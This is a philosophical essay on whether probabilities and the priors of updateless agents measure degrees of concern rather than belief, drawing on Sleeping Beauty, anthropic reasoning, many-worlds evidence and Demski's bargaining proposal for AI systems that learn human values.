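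These agents all agree on c(w), the weight on each world, but differ about q(x | w), the share of that weight that goes to each place in the world. If Beauty divides a world's whole weight equally among her wakings, each tails waking counts half as much as the heads waking, and she bets like a halfer. If every waking gets the same small share of a large world's weight, she bets like a thirder. Armstrong's results are therefore good evidence that the weights on places can express concern, but not that the weights on worlds can, since he takes those to be ordinary probabilities.

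### The presumptuous philosopher

In a famous objection to SIA by Nick Bostrom, physicists have narrowed the possibilities down to two theories. On one, the universe contains a trillion observers, and on the other, a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. He reasons from SIA that he is more likely to exist if there are more observers, so he is already a trillion trillion times as confident of the larger universe. He would still bet on it even if the experiment strongly favored the smaller one.

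For Armstrong, the right bet depends on what the philosopher cares about. He assumes there is one philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger, all of whom make the same bet. If the philosopher cares about everybody's winnings, he should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because a win in the larger universe is a win for a trillion trillion people. This is no stranger than other cases in which a huge benefit makes up for a small chance of getting it. If he is selfish, Armstrong says, he will bet at even odds, because he collects only one prize in either universe. But this is true only of a psychologically selfish philosopher. By Armstrong's own calculations, a physically selfish one would bet like the altruist, because he would probably never have existed in the smaller universe.

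Armstrong treats the doomsday argument in the same way. This argument uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably die out soon, because each of us is more likely to be among the humans born so far if there won't be many more. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity survives and grows to a total of a trillion people, and that otherwise it stops at 100 billion. An agent who cares about average wellbeing can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if a separate coin falls heads. The first pays out only if the benefit is averaged over a trillion people. The second may pay out when there are only 100 billion, so it is worth five and a half times as much to her. She thinks survival and heads are equally likely, but her preference for the second coupon makes her seem to expect doom, just as Mr. Smith's bets give a false impression of his beliefs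 about his wife's operation.

In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi looks for an answer between even odds and near certainty. In his example, two theories seem equally plausible, and under both there are a million worlds, one for each value of a physical constant from 1 to 1,000,000. Under theory A, life is possible in all of them. Under theory B, it is possible in only one, but the theory doesn't specify which. We measure our own constant and get 343,551. By SIA, theory B now has a probability of about one in a million. Matolcsi finds this too low, because even very good evidence that life needs a special constant could then hardly persuade us.

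OSAC, his framework of distributions with capped value, lets him care separately about the worlds that contain life. These are his weights, as multiples of the first:

| Distribution | Weight | How much of it he can affect |
|---|---|---|
| All worlds, on either theory | 1 | Half |
| All worlds if A is true | 0.1 | All |
| All worlds if B is true | 0.1 | Almost none |
| Worlds with life, on either theory | 0.5 | All |
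| Worlds with life if A is true | 0.05 | All |
| Worlds with life if B is true | 0.05 | All |

He can affect a total of 1.2, of which only the last 0.05 depends on B, so he would bet as if B had a probability of 4.2 per cent. But he thinks it likely that nobody can affect much of a distribution that includes lifeless worlds. Then only the last three rows matter, and the figure is 0.05 / 0.6, or about 8.3 per cent. Both figures are below the initial 50 per cent but far above one in a million, because a single inhabited world can account for the full 0.05 by itself.

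Matolcsi says he made up the numbers, and the result depends heavily on them. If he had given A and B 0.3 each instead of 0.1, and still given their inhabited worlds half as much, the answer would have been about 19 per cent. He also has to decide which distributions to include, and he doesn't think heads and tails deserve their own, because a coin toss is too mundane.

He faces this choice again with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that a few people feared would destroy the world. Faults delayed its start, and some wondered whether this was because everyone had died in the branches where it worked. Matolcsi supposes that it fails in one branch out of a hundred. If he cared separately about survivors in dangerous worlds where people had built the collider, a failure would greatly increase his influence through such worlds, and he would act as if the danger were much more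 likely. He instead compares the failure with all the inhabited branches of dangerous worlds, in most of which people chose not to build the collider, so the failure makes little difference. This conclusion seems sensible, but to reach it he has to choose a group of worlds to average over, much as users of SSA choose a reference class.

### Whether a question about the coin remains

Beauty can use these calculations to decide what to do, but perhaps not what to believe. Suppose she has placed all her bets and is about to lift a cup that covers the coin. How strongly should she expect to see heads?

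*If a tree falls on Sleeping Beauty* traces the dispute to an ambiguity in the word "probability". Halfers and thirders agree that heads comes up in half of all experiments and at a third of all wakings. Asking which credence is more accurate doesn't settle the dispute, because the answer depends on whether being wrong twice is worse than being wrong once. Let h be Beauty's credence in heads, and measure her error by squaring the distance between h and the truth. If we add up the errors at all her wakings, the expected total is 0.5(1 − h)² + 0.5 × 2h², which is lowest when h is 1/3. If we average the errors within each experiment instead, the second term becomes 0.5h², and the expected error is lowest when h is 1/2.

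DiGiovanni rejects the idea that beliefs are only tools for choosing actions. He asks whether someone who makes only one decision in her life, and whom no series of bets could exploit, should give up having beliefs. He thinks agents simply have degrees of confidence, and that principles about evidence should govern that confidence. He says it would be "bizarrely ad hoc" to adjust it to fit one's decision theory or how much one cares about other people. *Beauty and the Bets* similarly calls it a misconception that Beauty must switch between 1/2 and 1/3 when offered a different kind of bet.

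They are right about beliefs, but an updateless agent doesn't adjust its beliefs in this way. Its weight on heads stays at one half, and only the payoffs change when it bets with chocolate instead of dollars or is selfish instead of unselfish. DiGiovanni says it doesn't matter which of the rules shapes someone's beliefs if she follows the updateless version of his theory. He defends updating on one's own existence for agents who choose by their current beliefs. He thinks Beauty should commit on Sunday to refusing the waking bet if she can, but that if she hasn't, she has no reason to decide as if it were still Sunday.

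Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, also treats SIA and SSA as rival accounts of what to believe, and favours SIA. DiGiovanni quotes Carlsmith's surprise that people would rather distort their beliefs to get the right bets than simply make those bets. Carlsmith thinks someone who wonders how many observers there are may simply be curious. This fairly describes the physicists in the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, who would want to know how big the universe is even if nobody could bet on it.

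The policy sum shows that one possible answer to the physicists' question is ambiguous, though it doesn't settle the question. Suppose every philosopher announces that the universe is large. If the two theories start out equally likely, there is an even chance that everyone who says this is wrong. But if we imagine many such cases and count people, nearly all of those who say it are right. A curious person might reply that she wants to be right herself, in this one case, and isn't trying to raise the proportion of people who are right.

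Her reply raises the question of how likely she was to exist, which DiGiovanni finds a strange thing to ask. She should reason by SSA if she was bound to exist in any world suitable for her, and by SIA if she was more likely to exist in a world with more observers. DiGiovanni thinks both answers are defensible and leans slightly towards the first, while Carlsmith prefers SIA. Neither answer follows from anything Beauty could observe, and an updateless agent can choose its policy without one. That is a good reason to leave the question out of decision theory, although someone who wonders what is under the cup may still want an answer.

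## Whether concern can replace belief

People use their credences for more than making choices. They revise them in light of evidence, and they can check whether the things they called 90 per cent likely happen about nine times in ten. Credences also shape what people expect and what surprises them, and a theory can explain a result by making it likely. It isn't obvious how much of this an agent can still do with caring weights instead of credences.

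### Ninety ups in a hundred trials

Suppose two theories both imply that measuring an atom splits the world into an up branch and a down branch, but the first gives the up branch a Born weight of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. Alice measures 100 atoms and records 90 ups and 10 downs. If the weights were chances, each up would be nine times as likely on the first theory and each down nine times as likely on the second, so her record would favour the first by a factor of 9^80, or about 2 × 10^76. But on both theories all 2^100 possible records occur, each on some branch, so it was certain on either theory that somebody would get Alice's record.

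Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, distinguishes the problem of how experiments could support or undermine the many-worlds theory from the practical problem of how to act if you already believe it. A caring measure deals with the practical problem. On the first problem, she quotes the philosopher David Baker, who finds it hard to see how an experiment could confirm or refute a theory's "predictions" if they specify how much we should care about certain results.

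Treating the evidence as "this record occurs on some branch" would be a mistake. On a rival theory where only one result happens and up has a 90 per cent chance, Alice's exact record has a probability of about 8 × 10^(−15). On the first theory, which involves branching, the record is certain to occur on some branch. Her record would therefore favour branching by more than a hundred trillion to one, and every other record would favour it too. Greaves rejects this way of updating because it would create havoc. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* also warns that if believers in many worlds ignored Born weights, they could explain any freak result too easily.

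Greaves argues instead that the usual justifications for conditioning still work when the agent has nothing to be uncertain about except which theory is true. The accuracy argument, applied to Alice, shows how. She starts with a credence of 1/2 in each theory, and before a measurement she plans what each successor should believe. She cares about her successors in proportion to their Born weights, whatever those are. A successor who sees up counts for 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in her plan if the first theory is true, and for 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if the second is. To maximise the accuracy of these successors by her own weights, she should plan for them to be 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90 per cent confident of the first theory. She would get the same figure if the Born weights were chances. After 90 ups and 10 downs, the same calculation makes her nearly certain of the first theory.

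In this argument, Alice still has ordinary credences about which theory is true, and uses caring weights only for the branches within each theory. Somebody who thinks that all possible worlds exist can't use credences in quite this way, because on that view both kinds of multiverse are real. She wouldn't discover from a record like Alice's which kind exists, but she could adopt a policy of acting as if the first theory were true whenever she finds such a record, since most of the weight on these records is in multiverses of the first kind.

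### Learning from bets

In *Everett and evidence* (2008), Greaves and Myrvold wanted an account of evidence that doesn't presuppose many worlds, since the evidence for quantum mechanics is itself at stake. According to the abstract of Greaves's talk on their joint work, *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem* (2007), they build on the decision theory of Savage and de Finetti, which doesn't depend on any physics. Their agent has preferences among bets on a repeatable experiment.

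Suppose the order of the results makes no difference to her, so she would pay as much for a ticket on up-up-down as for one on down-up-up. De Finetti proved that if this is true for series of every length, she bets like someone who thinks that up has the same unknown chance in every trial. If she initially treats all values of that chance from 0 to 1 alike, she will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first result is up. After 90 ups in 100 trials, she will pay 91/102 of a dollar, or about 89 cents, for the same kind of ticket on the next trial. Her bets follow the observed frequency, although we haven't assumed that there are any chances or that only one result occurs. Greaves and Myrvold conclude that statistical evidence can confirm a branching theory in the same way as a theory of chances.

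An updateless agent can bet like this without changing its weights, just as it could forecast the balls from Dai's urn. Bets based on caring weights can therefore respond to evidence, which largely answers Baker.

But how they respond depends on what the agent cares about to begin with. If Alice cares equally about the successor who sees up and the one who sees down, whichever theory is true, an up successor counts for 0.25 on each theory. Her plan should then leave both theories at 50 per cent, however many ups she sees. Khawaja's *Conquering Mount Everett* even uses accuracy and exchangeability (the condition that order doesn't matter) to defend a branch-counting rule that disagrees with the Born rule. So Alice can use Greaves and Myrvold's tools to learn once she cares by Born weight, but they may not give her a reason to care that way.

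### Whether caring explains the record

David Albert, who proposed the joke rule about body mass, objects that the whole approach answers the wrong question. Physicists wanted to know why they record the frequencies they do, but an account of how a rational person would bet explains at most why people bet as they do.

Price adds that believers in many worlds have lost the usual way of settling disputes about weights. In a single world, people can check which weights match the long-run frequencies. If every result occurs, he points out, there is no single observed frequency to match. One of Alice's successors sees 90 ups and another sees 10, so the frequencies seem to them to support different theories. Price asks what it would even mean for the Born weights to be the right ones.

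Kent uses toy multiverses to make a similar point. In one, people press a button and see either 0 or 1. Each press replaces their universe with two copies, one for each digit, and neither copy has any weight. After 100 presses, people who have seen 90 zeros conclude that zero has a weight of about 0.9, and people who have seen 50 conclude that it has a weight of about a half. They all reason as Greaves and Myrvold recommend, but they are wrong because there are no weights to discover. Kent also argues that a multiverse could have weights that matter neither to decisions nor to evidence, and that weights could have one of these roles without the other. For example, Alice might use Born weights to decide what her successors should believe but care equally about each successor's happiness.

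Greaves and Myrvold could reply that no method works in every universe. If the digits in a single world followed no law of chance, people there would still see frequencies and might wrongly infer chances from them. The reply is fair, but Kent thinks that science in a single world could do without probabilities. We could look for the simplest theory that, together with a string of unexplained data, reproduces our observations. For example, a code designed for a 90 per cent chance of up can store a record like Alice's in about 47 bits, while one designed for a 10 per cent chance needs about 300. The first code describes the record better, and we can judge this without saying how likely the record was. Kent says this method has no counterpart for many worlds. One of Alice's successors could still compress her own record, but she would be describing her branch and not the multiverse, which contains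 every record.

In *Against Many Worlds*, one of the latest papers to continue this argument, Adlam and Barandes compare branches to marbles in a jar, where 43 of the 100 marbles are red. That proportion isn't the probability of anything until somebody draws a marble, and nobody draws a branch in this way. They also argue that Alice can't learn what to expect from past results, because every possible past is followed by every possible future, and what she has seen doesn't change the weights of the branches ahead of her. In their view, only very rare branches conform to the Born rule. We could add a rule that people should expect the heavier branches, but they think it would explain nothing and we could give a sceptic no reason to follow it.

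Baxter replies that these branches are rare only if we count every record equally. If up has a Born weight of 0.9, records with between 85 and 95 ups make up less than a trillionth of the possible records of 100 trials, but they have about 94 per cent of the total Born weight. He also argues that a theory can explain the statistics by making them highly probable, even if it postulates the law behind them without explaining it, as collapse theories do.

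This is a good reply for Baxter, but it doesn't help anybody who reads the weights as concern. Baxter postulates that Born weights are objective probabilities, so he can say that a record like Alice's was likely. If 94 per cent of her concern goes to successors with such records, it doesn't follow that the records were likely. If she asks why she has one of them instead of a record with 50 ups, Greaves can tell her what to conclude from her record, but can't say that it was to be expected.

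Garrabrant accepts a similar consequence for whole worlds. In his dialogue about the Game of Life, one speaker asks why we find ourselves in a simple world, which seems extremely unlikely unless simple worlds exist more than others. The other replies that "unlikely" presupposes a measure over the worlds. This reply is consistent, but it dismisses the request for an explanation, and the critics seem right that concern can't explain frequencies.

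### Forecasts that keep failing

A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* raised a simpler version of the worry. His coin flips had come up heads about half the time, and he asked whether treating probability as a measure of caring required giving up the idea that this regularity meant anything.

Caring weights don't have to be less responsive to evidence than credences are. Suppose that, at every toss, Carol cares 99 times as much about the worlds where the coin is about to land heads as about those where it is about to land tails. She bets at 99 to 1 on heads every time and loses about half her bets. Her losses never change how she bets, because she weights each toss independently of earlier results, but a Bayesian who began with the same numbers as credences wouldn't change either. Someone whose caring weights ignore only the order of the tosses would soon bet at about even odds.

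If 0.99 is Carol's credence, she is very badly calibrated, and a thousand tosses are enough to show it. If it is a caring weight, she can agree that she keeps losing and add that she does very well in the worlds she cares about most. A caring weight isn't a forecast, so the concern reading has no straightforward counterpart to bad calibration. We can call Carol's weights unusual, but her record doesn't make them incorrect.

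### Anticipation and surprise

In Garrabrant's dialogue, a sceptic objects that someone who merely cares more about simple worlds doesn't anticipate seeing simple things. The other speaker replies that he prepares for the cases where he sees simple things because he cares more about his actions in them, and asks how this differs from anticipation. The sceptic feels that there is a difference but can't say what it is.

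In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi gives a similar account. Anticipating an event means thinking about its consequences, which is useful if the event happens and a waste of time if it doesn't. Anticipation is therefore a bet with one's own time, and surprise is losing the bet, or getting into a situation one hasn't planned for.

How much people prepare for an event depends on what is at stake as well as how likely they think it is. A family might spend an evening planning how to escape a fire and no time planning for a night without one. On Matolcsi's account, an uneventful night should surprise them. He could avoid this implication by comparing only events with equal stakes, as he does when he bets with happy planets. But some things don't surprise people even though nobody plans for them, such as the number plate of the next car to drive past.

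People also have expectations when they have nothing left to prepare. A woman waiting for a jury to return has done everything she can, and she may spend the whole hour thinking about going home because that is more pleasant. She might still expect a conviction. Neither her plans nor how she spends her time reveals this expectation, though she could tell us about it. Her case illustrates an objection from one of Matolcsi's readers, that winning hypothetical bets and being likely are different concepts even if they lead to the same numbers.

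Greaves's original account of Alice also separates concern from anticipation, since Alice is sure she will see both results but cares more about the successor who sees up. If Garrabrant is right that preparing more for up is the same as anticipating it more, her account can't be correct. By the time she wrote about the epistemic problem, Greaves no longer objected to saying that Alice is uncertain. A version of an argument by Wallace had convinced her that people could reasonably talk this way, though she still thought the many-worlds interpretation didn't depend on it.

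Baxter discusses an example that shows why it is hard to do without ordinary uncertainty. Alice sleeps through the measurement and wakes in one of two identical rooms, depending on the result. Each room contains a sealed record of the result that sent her there. She can wonder which result her record shows, whether or not somebody else is waking up in the other room, and she may be surprised when she opens it. She is wondering about a fact, not about how much she cares about each room, though her caring may determine how she bets.

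A commenter under Dai's post suggested that our confidence that the world is simple could be what it feels like to care about worlds in proportion to their simplicity. If so, concern would explain why people have expectations. But those expectations could still be about what will happen, just as fear can be about a snake even if we evolved fear because it keeps us alive.

### Caring only about winning the lottery

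In the discussion of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a reader suggested to Dai that if people can choose what to care about, perhaps they should care only about worlds where everything goes well for them. The reader said that, according to science, the world may do horrible things to him, including killing him. If there is no fact about which world is real, he would rather adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, under which everything works out the way he wants.

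Dai answered that thinking something doesn't make it so. He argued that the right decisions depend on a person's preferences in a lawful way, and that the reader presumably also cares about worlds where things go badly and wants to make them better. Another reply compared the reader's suggestion to changing your utility function so that everything has infinite utility, which would raise your score without improving anything you care about.

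The reader still objected that there are infinitely many worlds where he gets what he wants without trying, so he saw no reason to spend any effort on the others. Dai asked him to imagine a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, and asked whether he would then put all his money into lottery tickets. If he would go on living much as before, Dai argued, he must already care more about simple worlds. The reader said this was a good point and that he would have to think about it.

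We can make Dai's reply more precise by treating adopting new weights as an act. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning $1 million. A man with $10,000 in savings currently cares about the winning worlds in proportion to their chances. If he makes himself care only about worlds where he wins, he will spend all his savings on 5,000 tickets. By his current weights, these tickets are worth 5,000 × $1,000,000 / 10,000,000 = $500, so the change would cost him $9,500. He has a strong reason not to make it, just as someone who loves her children has a strong reason not to take a pill that would make her indifferent to them.

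Having such weights is also different from wishful thinking as we usually understand it. A wishful thinker believes he will win. Somebody who cares only about the winning worlds may know that nearly all the people like him will lose, but he doesn't mind what happens to them, which seems callous rather than optimistic.

These replies work for people who already have ordinary concerns. They don't show that someone who had always cared only about worlds where he wins the lottery would be making a mistake. Losing every week for ten years wouldn't prove him wrong, because he might care only about worlds where he loses for ten years and then wins. Most of us couldn't treat his lottery tickets as a matter of taste, just as Matolcsi couldn't treat even odds on Bigfoot that way. Under the concern reading, we can explain why hardly anybody lives like this, but we can't say that his confidence is unjustified.

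### How somebody else can be mistaken

Garrabrant argues in *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* that beliefs can still be mistaken under the concern reading. People want some things for their own sake (terminal values) and others because they expect them to help (instrumental values). An instrumental value can be mistaken, as when someone wants a useless medicine because they expect it to make them well.

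Garrabrant divides beliefs into terminal and instrumental ones in the same way. For him, to believe something is to care more about the worlds where it is true. A terminal belief, such as a general preference for simple worlds, is not derived from anything else. An instrumental belief is one a person holds because she thinks it follows from her terminal beliefs. Garrabrant returns to his coin with a 90 per cent chance of heads and imagines that you assign heads only 50 per cent. You prefer simple worlds, and you conclude that this coin will behave like other coins. But you have overlooked that he chose the coin for a thought experiment about unfair coins. Your conclusion therefore doesn't follow from your terminal beliefs, and you are mistaken by your own standards.

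People often make ordinary errors because they reason badly or forget something they know, and we can correct them without discussing what they ultimately care about. We can correct most people who believe in Bigfoot in the same way, since they probably share our general assumptions about evidence and have applied them carelessly.

But on this account, people can be wrong only by reasoning badly. If the man with the lottery tickets cares terminally about the worlds where he wins, his belief that he will win follows from what he cares about, and Garrabrant can't call it false. A reader asked whether caring only about universes where God exists amounts to being certain that God exists. The reply was that someone who cares this way should act as if God exists, if her idea of God is consistent, and that she isn't objectively wrong in any sense. Subjective Bayesians also allow very strange priors,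 but they can still say that when two people hold opposite beliefs about God, one of them is right. Garrabrant can't say this if he thinks that both kinds of universe exist and that we are in all the ones that fit our experience.

### The charge of changing the subject

Many of these objections have a common form:

1. Whether a credence is accurate depends on how things are.
2. A caring weight isn't accurate or inaccurate, because two agents can weight worlds differently and agree on every fact.
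3. So a caring weight isn't a credence.
4. Somebody who asks how likely it is that the coin fell heads wants to know what credence to have.
5. So someone who answers with a caring weight has changed the subject.

Supporters of the concern reading generally have to accept the second premise, because it is part of what they mean by concern. They can respond to the charge in two ways.

One defence is that concern fills the role of probability, and that people who ask about probability need nothing more. This challenges the fourth premise, because a question about likelihood would then be a request for whatever fills that role. To identify the role, Greaves imagines many-worlds quantum mechanics without any weights. She thinks such a theory would fail in exactly two ways: it couldn't guide our actions, and our evidence couldn't support it. If caring weights solve both problems, they fill the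 whole role of probability.

Price agrees that we should understand probability through its use, but he thinks its use begins with uncertainty. He compares probabilities to maps that people draw to show where to find food and water. It is no mystery that they consult the maps when they are thirsty, because that is what the maps are for. People similarly use probabilities to make decisions when they don't know something that matters. He asks what need the Born weights are supposed to meet if Alice knows everything relevant. Greaves can answer that Alice still has to weigh her successors against each other. This is a real need, but Greaves's list of two roles leaves out the use of probabilities when there is no decision to make, for example to find out whether a result calls for an explanation.

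Concern could replace at most the prior over worlds. When a reader asked about the 10,000th digit of π, even Garrabrant said that uncertainty about mathematics still gets ordinary probabilities, and that only uncertainty about which world one is in becomes a matter of values. An updateless agent needs such probabilities, for example to judge how likely Omega's program is to predict its answer correctly, and it would be making a mistake if it judged this by how much it cared.

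Matolcsi offers the other defence in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. He admits that he is changing the subject, but only for questions where he thinks probability has stopped being useful, such as whether he is in a simulation or whether Jesus rose from the dead. If somebody asks him about Jesus, he can say only that, for complicated philosophical reasons, he mostly acts as if Jesus was an ordinary human, which he finds awkward. His probabilities for everyday questions such as rain assume that the world is material, but assuming this when asked about Jesus would defeat the purpose of the question.

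The view that probabilities measure caring has unexpected support from critics of many worlds. At the end of *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes say their argument probably also applies to priors, anthropic reasoning and the simulation hypothesis, where they doubt that anyone can derive rationally compelling probabilities. This doubt doesn't commit them to treating probabilities as weights of concern, and in quantum mechanics they reject the theory that needs the probabilities.

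One of Matolcsi's readers thought he was giving up too quickly. Most Bayesians would treat strange results as a sign that a particular prior is flawed and try to repair it, and people can also just say that they don't know. This seems reasonable for the resurrection, which either happened in our history or didn't. A person can be very unsure whether it happened, and have no good way to assign it a probability, without the question being about what she values. It is less clear that there is anything to be unsure about when someone asks how likely our laws of physics were before anyone had observed anything. If every possible set of laws holds in some world, the question can't be which of them are real.

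## The prior as part of an AI system's values

If the weights an updateless AI system assigns to possible worlds are degrees of concern, they are part of its values. Its designers would then need to get the weights right as well as the utility function, because a system that shares our goals could still act against our wishes if it cares about the wrong worlds.

Suppose two updateless systems value money exactly as we do, and Omega asks each for $100 after its coin lands tails. As before, a system pays only if its weight on the heads world is above 1/101, or about 0.0099. System A has a weight of 0.5 on heads, so it pays. System B has a weight of 0.005, so paying is worth 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100, a loss of $49.50, and it refuses. Both systems know that the coin fell tails, and sharing everything else they know would not change either system's answer.

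If A and B updated, they would both refuse after seeing the coin. Shared evidence also tends to lead updating systems to agree on other questions. Suppose one starts with even odds on a theory and the other with odds of 1,000 to 1 against it, and both then make the same 20 observations, each twice as likely if the theory is true. The first then gives odds of about a million to one in favour of the theory and the second about a thousand to one, so both are more than 99.9 per cent confident. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* describes a classical guarantee of this kind, that a Bayesian's beliefs almost surely merge with the true hypothesis.

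The guarantee doesn't cover every prior or every way of using one. In the LessWrong discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, one participant says some priors never lead to optimal behaviour, even with unlimited observations. This participant worries about updateless superintelligences, which would do whatever looks best from their priors. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reportedly thinks the superintelligences people might actually build would very probably avoid the problem.

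### Correcting beliefs and respecting values

Yudkowsky has proposed that an AI should act on humanity's Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they were better informed, partly by replacing their false beliefs with true ones. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), Dai points out that such an AI would treat people's values with much more respect than their beliefs. Whether a person's prior counts as a belief or a value therefore matters.

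This AI could treat Ann and Beth differently, even though they always make the same choices about umbrellas. Suppose it decides that the correct weight on rain is 0.5. Ann already has this weight, so the AI takes an umbrella for her. It lowers Beth's weight from 0.8 to 0.5 but keeps her utilities, which count the umbrella as a gain of 6.25 if it rains and a loss of 10 if it stays dry. The umbrella is now worth 0.5 × 6.25 − 0.5 × 10 = −1.875, so the AI doesn't take one for Beth. If it had treated her 0.8 as a degree of concern, it would have taken one.

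One of Dai's readers thought the choice between these descriptions didn't matter because it doesn't affect behaviour. Dai answered that it does affect what Yudkowsky's AI would do, and that if it shouldn't, that counts against the proposal. His answer seems right, because two descriptions that fit all of a person's choices equally well can stop being equivalent once somebody corrects one half of each.

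### Puppies and rainbows

Designers might hope to have the system learn human values so that they don't have to write them down. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski asks whether an updateless system can do this. In his example, people value either puppies or rainbows, and the system initially gives each possibility a probability of one half. Within three seconds of starting up, it has seen enough of people to know which they value.

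Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to produce. Making the thing people don't value is worth nothing. The system's policy can be to always make the same thing or to choose based on what it learns.

In the simplest case, people care only about what happens in their own world. Making whatever they want is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies. The updateless system therefore learns what people value and acts on it, as an updating system would.

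People may also have nosy preferences, which concern what happens in other worlds. Demski credits the problem and the name to the researcher Diffractor. Suppose that people who love puppies want them just as much in the world where people love rainbows, and vice versa. Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, because rainbow lovers value the rainbows in both worlds. Making what people want in each world is still worth 95.

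| Policy | Preferences about one's own world | Nosy preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people don't want | 0 | 95 |
| Make what people want | 95 | 95 |

The system therefore makes rainbows even after it has learned that people want puppies. Learning this doesn't change which policy is best according to its prior.

A small change in the prior would reverse the result. If p is the initial probability that people love puppies, always making puppies is worth 180p and always making rainbows is worth 200(1 − p). Making puppies is better if p is above about 52.6 per cent. So a system that starts at 52 per cent fills both worlds with rainbows, and one that starts at 53 per cent fills both with puppies. Without nosy preferences, any system that gave each possibility some weight would make what people want.

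The preferences must be very nosy to cause trouble in this example. If people care n times as much about the other world as about their own, always making rainbows is worth 50(1 + n), which exceeds the 95 from making what people want only if n is above 0.9. But if a universe of puppies were worth 10 instead of 90, making what people want would be worth 55, and n would only have to exceed 0.1. The danger is greatest when one of the things people might value is much easier to produce than the other.

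Demski argues that the utility of one world can depend on events in another because a world can contain information about other worlds. Somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and mathematics contains a description of both. Garrabrant's speaker, who hopes that creatures in an unrun Game of Life survive, has nosy preferences. So does anybody who thinks that cruelty would be bad even in a world where everyone approved of it. Demski therefore doesn't want to assign nosy preferences a probability of zero.

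### Bargaining between hypotheses

His remedy is to treat the hypotheses about human values like parties to a negotiation. If they can't reach a deal, the system follows the policy that an updating system would choose, written π_b. For any other policy π, we work out how much it gains over π_b according to each hypothesis, and multiply the gains. The system chooses the policy with the largest product:

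argmax_π Π_i [E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π_b)]

Here E(u | H_i, π) is the expected utility of π if hypothesis H_i is true. The formula comes from John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. Demski also suggests raising each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, which makes the result depend less on how we divide the prior into hypotheses.

A commenter noticed that the formula can select a bad policy because the product of two losses is positive. When preferences aren't nosy, π_b scores 100 if people love rainbows and 90 if they love puppies. A policy of making what people don't want scores zero in both cases, so its "gains" are −100 and −90, and their product is 9,000. The formula would select this policy, which is the worst one available. The problem can be fixed by considering only policies that score at least as well as π_b under every hypothesis, as is usual in Nash bargaining.

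With this restriction, the system can't fill both worlds with rainbows even if preferences are nosy, since that would lower the puppy lovers' score from 90 to 0. No policy in the example improves on π_b for both hypotheses, so the system can make what people want. (If preferences are perfectly nosy, it could also make rainbows for the puppy lovers and puppies for the rainbow lovers. Even a slight preference for one's own world would exclude this.)

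Bargaining can also produce gains. Suppose instead that a universe of puppies is worth 180 in the rainbow world and a universe of rainbows is worth 200 in the puppy world. With perfectly nosy preferences, swapping raises the rainbow lovers' score from 100 to 200 and the puppy lovers' from 90 to 180. The system then makes only rainbows in the puppy world, and people there never see the puppies they want. Demski's guarantee that each hypothesis does at least as well as under an updating system doesn't cover what people get in the world where they live.

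No change improves the bargain for one hypothesis without making it worse for another, so complete class theorems imply that the bargain maximizes expected utility for some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior and distinguishes it from the "honest" one the system started with. In the original nosy example, the fair prior gives the puppy hypothesis a probability of 10/19, at which all four policies tie. Replacing an honest prior with a fair one seems odd if priors are beliefs, but it is easier to understand if they measure concern, because the change is then a decision about how much each possible set of human values should count. In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, Demski says that an updateless agent's probabilities feel more like a "caring measure".

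He had worked through a smaller bargain in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Omega visits five times but uses one coin toss for all the visits. The agent has $500 in each world, and every $100 it pays in the tails world earns it $10,000 in the heads world. If the agent maximizes the equally weighted sum of its final wealth in the two worlds, it pays all five times. If it maximizes the product instead, it pays twice, since 20,500 × 300 = 6.15 million, compared with 4.2 million for one payment and 6.1 million for three.

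Maximizing the product is like maximizing a weighted sum in which a world's weight falls as it gets richer. The worlds start with equal weight. After two payments the heads world has about 1.4 per cent of the weight, and after three it would have about 0.7 per cent, which is below the 0.99 per cent needed to justify paying. An agent that maximizes the product therefore cares about the world where it would have won, but will make only limited sacrifices for it.

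This example assumes that the agent would have nothing in either world without a deal. If we instead apply the 2025 formula with heads and tails as separate hypotheses, the starting point is refusing to pay. Paying makes the agent worse off in the tails world, so the restriction excludes it, and the system refuses Omega even once. To keep the original updateless answer, designers would have to put heads and tails in the same hypothesis, which resembles the grouping of worlds in Demski's later *Coherent Care*.

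The method also fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites, because any gain according to one is an equal loss according to the other. Suppose a policy gains 1,000 according to a third hypothesis and doesn't change the outcome according to the opposed pair. Its product is 1,000 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for π_b, so the formula gives the system no reason to choose it. If every hypothesis has an opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, no policy can gain according to one hypothesis without losing according to another. He suggests looking for a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes people's real values, and ignoring the rest. Somebody would then have to decide which hypotheses to include.

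### Whether rainbows are the right answer

One commenter thought that the system in the nosy example should simply make rainbows. If people don't care which world contains the things they value, there is no point in finding out which world we are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The commenter suspected that the example seems troubling only because real people want the system to follow a good process for discovering their values, and the example leaves this wish out.

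Demski agrees that the system should make rainbows if an even split between puppies and rainbows is the best description of what we want. But the split might describe our uncertainty about values we already have. If we actually love puppies, making only rainbows is a catastrophe that the system could have avoided. He argues that bargaining serves our true values better, whatever they are.

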